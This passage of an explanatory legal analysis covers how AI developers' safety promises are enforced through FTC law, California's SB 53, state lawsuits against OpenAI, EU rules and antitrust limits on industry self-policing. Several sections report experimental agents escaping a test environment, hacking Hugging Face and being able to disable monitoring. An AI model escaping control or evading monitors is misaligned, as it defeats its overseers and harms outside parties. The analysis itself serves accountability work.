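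A deception case also does little for people who never dealt with the company. If Dunmore's model damages a hospital's computers, the hospital can't claim it was misled by a sales page it never read. The FTC could still act for Dunmore's customers, but the case would be about what those customers believed, not the damage to the hospital.

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, and a practice can be unfair even if no one made a promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the injury. This test fits the hospital example better than deception does, though it makes the promise largely irrelevant.

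### Why a first case usually ends in an order

Section 5 sets no civil penalty for a first deceptive act. If the FTC proves that Dunmore misled its customers about the report, the usual result is an order to stop.

Until 2021 the FTC could often get money anyway. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows a federal court to grant a permanent injunction, and for decades courts also used it to make companies repay their customers. That ended with *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about Scott Tucker, whose companies misled borrowers about the cost of payday loans. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned a trial court's $1.27 billion award because Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which stop conduct rather than make companies pay for what they have already done. The justices noted that other parts of the Act authorise payments, but under conditions that the FTC could avoid by using Section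 13(b).

The FTC still has several ways to obtain money, but most of them fit a first broken safety promise badly:

| Route to money | What the FTC needs | A first broken AI safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for violating an order | An earlier order against the same company | Not available |
| Penalty or refunds for violating a rule | A trade regulation rule that covers the conduct | Not available without a new rule |
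| Penalty after a Notice of Penalty Offenses | A litigated order against similar conduct, and proof that the company knew of it | Possible if an old decision is close enough |
| Refunds under Section 19 | A final order, then proof in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Possible, but only for what customers lost |
| Settlement | The company's agreement | Available |

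Refunds would probably be small, because Dunmore's subscribers paid for a working chatbot and got one. Those who would have paid less without the promise may have lost part of the price. People who used a free version lost no money. The total refunded would therefore have little to do with how dangerous the untested model was.

If Dunmore were under an order that required a report before each release, a late report could bring a civil penalty for each day of delay. The FTC would no longer have to prove that a reasonable consumer cared about the report, because the duty would come from the order.

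Some first cases do lead to monetary judgments or settlements. DiResta describes a proposed order with an $18 million judgment against Air AI, a company accused of making false claims about earnings and refunds. Air AI sold business opportunities and used telemarketing, which FTC rules already cover. In another case, a media conglomerate and two smaller firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices but actually used email lists from data brokers. Both cases concerned false claims about what was being sold and customers who paid for something they did not get, which is harder to establish when a company has failed to publish a safety report.

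States can be quicker to punish. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without an earlier order. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related advertising statute against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum.

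### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception claim, for which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

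The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies whom it didn't name, according to a 26 October report by Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had told them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

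The demands are not accusations, and the FTC has not said publicly which of the companies' statements it doubts. It may bring no case, or one about privacy or pricing that has little to do with safety promises.

The FTC's relationship with the White House also makes the outcome harder to predict. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI. When Ferguson set aside the Rytr order in 2025, he stressed its burden on innovation. By October 2026, he agreed with other officials that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. A company negotiating a 20-year order might wonder which concern would matter more to the next chairman.

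### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The agency argued that AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their products aim to give accurate answers and do what users ask. Under this theory, a company may deceive consumers if it designs a system to pursue a different goal without telling them. The FTC's examples, as listed by Inside Privacy, include changing outputs to advance an ideology, satisfy political pressure or avoid liability under a state law.

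Ordinary mistakes would not usually count as deception, though misleading customers about how often they happen might. A company could also protect itself by disclosing the other goal prominently enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be prominent enough.

The proposal is about accuracy, but its reasoning could extend to safety. If a company implicitly promises accuracy by selling a chatbot as a useful tool, it presumably also promises something about safety when it advertises the chatbot as safe. The disclosure standard would also make it harder for Dunmore to advertise its test reports on the sales page while reserving the right elsewhere to skip them.

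But the same theory could penalise safety measures. A developer that trains a model to withhold instructions for making a weapon is steering it away from what the user asked for. Most users probably expect some refusals, and a developer can disclose them. Still, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), companies are likely to argue that enforcement could punish particular views about safety, and that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague to apply. The FTC would likely reply that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements.

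The FTC took comments until 31 July, and DiResta still described the statement as a proposal on 19 August. Even a final version would not bind companies directly, but it would show them which cases the FTC wanted to bring.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that July in which experimental models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The case comes closest so far to testing whether a broken safety promise can be punished as deception, because the state relies partly on OpenAI's public statements about its testing.

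Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* explains, and that it created a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so the state could win on that claim alone without a ruling on whether breaking a safety promise is deception.

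In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with several assurances:

- It tested its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage.
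- It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.

The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Most of these assurances are closer to Dunmore's promise of a report than to its stated aim. OpenAI either did or didn't carry out "constant oversight", and logs and staff emails could show which. It can't easily argue that its plans changed, because it was describing its current practice. "Appropriate safeguards" is vaguer, and OpenAI might say it thought its safeguards were appropriate at the time. It could also argue that few customers chose ChatGPT because of how the company ran its research.

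California wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, stop violating the law and pay civil penalties. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thought a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and he expected the exchange of evidence before trial to give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep much of that evidence private.

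On the complaint's title page, the state cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not California's frontier AI law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also describes only the consumer and nuisance claims. The state could still use the frontier law, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, which include violations of other statutes. But the frontier law's duty to report incidents probably wouldn't help the state. KQED reported that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

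OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem all the major AI labs had found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI denies this and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

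The point about other labs is a reasonable objection to selective enforcement but a weak defence to deception. If OpenAI told customers it had constant oversight when it did not, the statement was false whatever its rivals were doing. The objection is stronger against the nuisance claim, where a judge might consider what precautions a careful developer would have taken.

The case has barely begun, and no judge has ruled on the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had repeated in his weekly newsletter the accusation that OpenAI disregarded red flags.

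### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its own deceptive practices law, mostly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. The state is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or staying silent about them, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Florida later asked for a temporary ban on OpenAI doing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

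At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California filed its case. Those suits are easier in one respect, because the people OpenAI allegedly misled are also the people its product allegedly hurt.

Florida may also be testing a numerical promise. According to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, a commentary on a small website, the state alleges that OpenAI spent 1 to 2 per cent of its computing power on safety after promising 20 per cent. If that is right, the case would show how much the wording of a promise can matter. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to controlling AI systems more capable than people. That fixed amount became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips, so OpenAI could have spent well under 20 per cent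 of its current computing power in a given year without breaking the promise, although 1 per cent might still be too little.

### Will companies promise less?

Dunmore could have avoided a deception case by promising nothing. If regulators punish companies that break safety promises but not companies that make none, a cautious lawyer will advise Dunmore to delete its promise about test reports and keep the sentence about its aims.

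Privacy law gives some reason to worry that punishing broken promises could lead companies to make vaguer or weaker ones. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, and the law firm Kelley Drye describes those policies as famous for being opaque or overly complex. Fear of liability is a plausible cause, though companies also have complicated uses of data to describe. AI companies have also weakened their promises to pause development, but this is less convincing evidence because they had other reasons, including competition, and acted before any court had punished a developer for breaking a safety promise.

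Liability may discourage candour even more than it discourages promises. In the California case, the state argues that the July incident was foreseeable because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also cites the company's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Outsiders want developers to publish findings like these. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes by July 2026. A prosecutor would have much less to quote against a rival that had kept quiet about its own escapes.

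One reply is that the public loses little when a company withdraws a promise it did not intend to keep. False promises also hurt careful developers, because customers can't tell which company is telling the truth. If Dunmore can advertise test reports without writing any, a rival that spends six weeks on testing gets no credit for it. Punishing Dunmore makes the rival's promise more believable, which gives the rival more reason to make it.

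Companies also have commercial reasons to keep talking about safety. A developer that wants to sell to banks and hospitals will have to answer their questions about testing, and it can't switch entirely to vague language if they insist on specific answers. But this pressure applies only to risks customers care about. A bank will ask whether a model leaks its data but may never ask whether it could help someone make a weapon.

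Regulators can reduce the harm by choosing their cases carefully. If Dunmore announces before release that the report will be late and explains why, it has broken its promise but has hardly deceived the people who subscribe afterwards. The FTC could leave such companies alone and pursue those that hide a breach. It could also decline to use a company's own warnings against it, unless the company was telling customers something different at the time. Developers would then have a reason to admit failures early. But they would have to trust the FTC to keep to this policy, and state attorneys general could ignore it.

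None of this helps when a developer makes no promises and discloses nothing. Deception law can prohibit the developer from lying about its tests, but requiring it to publish them takes a statute.

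## Which laws oblige AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks?

California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act has much the same effect. A developer can break these laws even if it has made no promises to customers.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. He had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 1047 would have banned some releases, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

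*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

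| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, with basic facts such as its intended uses | Yes, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
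| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what the company does when a model reaches a threshold, and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must then comply with the framework.

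This makes a broken promise much easier to prove. Suppose the framework of Dunmore, the AI developer in the earlier example, requires a test for biological weapons skills before every release, and Dunmore skips the test. In a deception case, the state would have to show that Dunmore made a claim likely to mislead its customers. Under SB 53, the state has to show only that the framework required the test and that Dunmore skipped it. The framework must also cover models that Dunmore uses internally, which its customers may never have heard of.

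SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. These bans do not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception does not apply to violations of the framework itself, so Dunmore could owe a penalty even if it honestly misread its own rules.

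A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature and other government bodies, but the office's annual report, required from 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

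### What a breach costs

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private individuals cannot sue over a breach, although employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a risk.

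The smallest company that has to publish a framework has annual revenue of $500 million. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that, or about 17 and a half hours' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and has probably risen since. At $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' revenue.

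A company of that size takes in about $385 million a week. If releasing a model one week early raised that week's revenue by 1 per cent, the company would gain $3.8 million, so even a certain penalty of $1 million would not deter it. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, such as a skipped test, a missing report and a false statement about both. But unlike the FTC Act, the penalty clause does not count each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. A lawsuit could still hurt the company in other ways, especially if its customers are banks or governments.

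### Does the threshold cover the most capable models?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations the way the statute does, some of the most capable models do not legally count as "frontier models" in California.

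Anthropic would still be covered by SB 53, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But the framework the law requires has to cover only frontier models. Anthropic could release a smaller model without the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models, and the state only "encourages" developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Anthropic may well apply the same precautions to these models voluntarily.

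One advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that a company can work out before training whether a model will be covered, even though it can't yet know how capable the model will be. However, outsiders can't easily check the figure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so the attorney general might wrongly assume that a model was covered.

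California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take a new law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability.

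The table of capability levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models that reach the High level for cybersecurity. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put the required protection in place.

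OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, and that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for the safeguards report that such a risk would require.

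The Midas Project's reading of the table is better. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that explains the risk, and the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. Another table gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. OpenAI could also argue that the requirement never applied, because it had classified the model as High only as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

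Courts tend to read an unclear penalty law in favour of the accused, partly because people deserve fair warning of what is illegal. That reasoning is weaker when a developer wrote the rule it is accused of breaking, and reading safety frameworks this way would give developers a reason to write them vaguely. A judge might instead borrow from contract law, which often reads an unclear term against the party that drafted it. That would give developers a reason to write clearly.

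No court has had to decide whether OpenAI violated California's new AI safety law, as a watchdog claims and OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

A breach is easier to identify when a framework sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, but under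 it the attorney general would have had a far simpler case against xAI than against OpenAI.

Gallagher also describes a dispute at Google over what counts as a new model. In February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for the model Google said it was based on. Google pointed to the older model's published safety evaluations and later said it had done additional ones. SB 53 requires a new report when a company releases a "substantially modified" model, but the company's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

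### When a company changes its framework

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had reportedly operated on their own for days, which made it harder to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Several safety experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to halt further development. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, conceded that the framework's wording left room for dispute (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). To be Critical, a model may need to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified.

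The next month OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after finding that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also added monitoring that used about 20 per cent more computing power. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and required stronger safeguards.

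OpenAI therefore did more than quietly drop its promise, but it was rewriting its most important rule just as a model reached it. SB 53 allows this. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. The new version could be in place for up to a month before the public sees it, and SB 53 does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

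A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the legally binding document. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, because it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If the promise was only in the voluntary policy, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change.

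Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said one reason for changing it was that it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A legal penalty for breaking a strict framework could increase that pressure, so it would be safest to combine the penalty with an outside check on the developer's tests.

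### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a version that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's version set these at $10 million and $30 million. The higher penalty for repeat violations is useful against a company that treats the first as a business expense, but a company with annual revenue of $20 billion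 takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes.

Illinois built on both laws and, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, was the first state to require third-party audits. Its law also requires safety protocols and incident reports, and it sets civil penalties. The Midas Project had to infer from a published document that OpenAI lacked misalignment safeguards. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for evidence of them earlier. Audits in Illinois may also help other states, because a company is likely to use much the same procedures everywhere.

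### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the Act probably covers many of the Claude models that fall below it. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

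Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office.

AI developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act either way. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

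Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

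If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle by making them binding, much as it did with TikTok's under the Digital Services Act.

### Who will check?

SB 53 does not require anyone to verify that a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders made the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, which would be harder to do with a company that published less.

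On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, moving California towards outside checks. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework".

California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state. Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, have a financial interest that could affect its judgement, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past year. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification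 organisations" with government credentials.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives companies some reason to commission one, but a company that expects to fail the audit has a stronger reason not to. The independence rules also let the company choose and pay its auditor, as Google and Facebook did with the assessors of their privacy programmes.

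On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. On 18 November, California recommended new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

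### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to that year's defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

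On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to do nothing federally and tell the states to do nothing either. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, its proposal included no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.

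In June, OpenAI suggested a compromise in which Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism". Developers would have one set of rules to follow, and people in every state would be covered, but states could no longer add requirements, as Illinois did with audits. If Congress copied only the duties that all three states share, those duties could become the most that the law requires of developers in any state.

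SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that chooses the federal rule breaks California law if it then fails to follow that rule.

### Should companies set their own bar?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law had listed the required tests in 2023, companies might now have to run tests that every model passes or every model fails. Under SB 53, a company can replace an obsolete test within weeks.

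*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose information that can guide stricter laws later. The report accepts that California still needs stronger evaluation of models and better information about serious incidents. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though its concessions do not favor the industry.

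Critics reply that companies will write frameworks they can easily keep. Stanford Law School says that SB 53 provides disclosure of intentions, but that reducing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Even Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough". An audit alone would not solve the problem of easily kept frameworks, since a company that promises only to "consider" a pause would pass.

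Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, in which companies follow standards written by an independent board under a federal regulator's supervision. That would stop each developer from setting its own standards, but accountants had decades of experience, while AI developers still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities. Legislators could start with rules that don't depend on settled science. They could require a company to give notice before it weakens a framework, forbid it to apply the weaker version to a model it has already tested, and let the regulator reject terms that no one could breach.

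## Could AI companies lawfully police one another?

AI companies can lawfully share safety tests, and their industry body can usually expel a member that breaks its rules. But if they agree to delay their products, or to stop dealing with a company that won't cooperate, they may break the Sherman Act even when their concern for safety is sincere. Congress can allow stricter policing by giving a private body legal powers under a regulator's supervision, as it has done for stockbrokers and horse racing.

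### The dressmakers' tribunal

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America was a trade association of 176 clothing manufacturers that wanted to stop cheaper rivals from copying its members' dresses. No copyright or patent protected the designs, so members registered them with the Guild and refused to supply any shop that sold copies. The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect shops, and its tribunals, which included an appeal stage, decided whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those that broke the rules, in one case $1,500.

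About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. Most shops needed some of its members' clothes because those members sold more than 60 per cent of higher-priced women's garments. The Guild had inspections and a damaging sanction, which most voluntary commitments lack.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against the whole scheme. The Court objected that the Guild had become "an extra-governmental agency" that wrote rules for interstate commerce and punished offenders in its own tribunals. It held that the FTC did not have to hear the Guild's evidence that its methods were reasonable and benefited workers and consumers. It also said that competitors could not organise a boycott to suppress copying, even if copying were illegal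 in every state.

The heater makers would run the same risk if they agreed not to supply any shop that stocked Northfield's untested heaters, though any one of them could decide on its own not to supply those shops.

### What an industry body may require

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Courts once treated boycotts this way too, but the Supreme Court has since narrowed the per se rule to cover only some of them.

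In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative for office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. An industry body can therefore usually enforce its membership rules if companies can compete without belonging to it.

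Courts treat standards similarly. Standards often help competition, because customers can compare products that have passed the same test, but a company can also use them to keep out a rival. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire safety association writes and many state and local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where a proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic conduit manufacturer $3.8 million, according to the appeals court's opinion. The law triples antitrust damages, so the award became $11.4 million.

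Companies may lobby governments together even if they want to harm a rival, and the steel company argued that it had only been trying to influence a future law. The Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members included people with a financial interest in the result. It was more tolerant of standards that rest on experts' objective judgement and are set under procedures that stop interested members from biasing them.

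A standards body can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on a professional society's committee had used its boiler safety code to cast doubt on a competitor's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved what they did. An AI standards body would face the same risk if a developer's employee on its technical committee arranged for a rival's model to fail an assessment.

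### A shared test, an expulsion and a delay

Suppose Dunmore and four other AI developers agree to test every new model for biological weapons skills by the same method. This is the safest agreement they might make, because each company still decides what to release and when. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that statement could be a model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, though it would not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates.

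The developers would have to be more careful with unreleased models, since test results can reveal what a rival is about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such work. Felstead (2025) argues more broadly in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter companies from collaborating even when the benefit is clear. One solution is to send unreleased models to an independent laboratory that warns the other developers about a dangerous flaw without describing the product. The companies would also need a good reason for any test that only they could afford.

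Suppose the five companies form an association that requires an annual audit, and it expels Dunmore for skipping one. If Dunmore loses only a logo and a seat at meetings, the expulsion is probably lawful. It is harder to defend if banks and insurers deal only with developers the association has certified, because Dunmore then needs membership to compete. The association would have a stronger case if it applied the rule to everyone and left the decision to people who don't work for Dunmore's rivals. If its members also persuaded cloud companies to stop renting computing power to Dunmore, they would be close to repeating the dressmakers' boycott. The association's legal risk therefore increases as it puts more effective pressure on members to comply.

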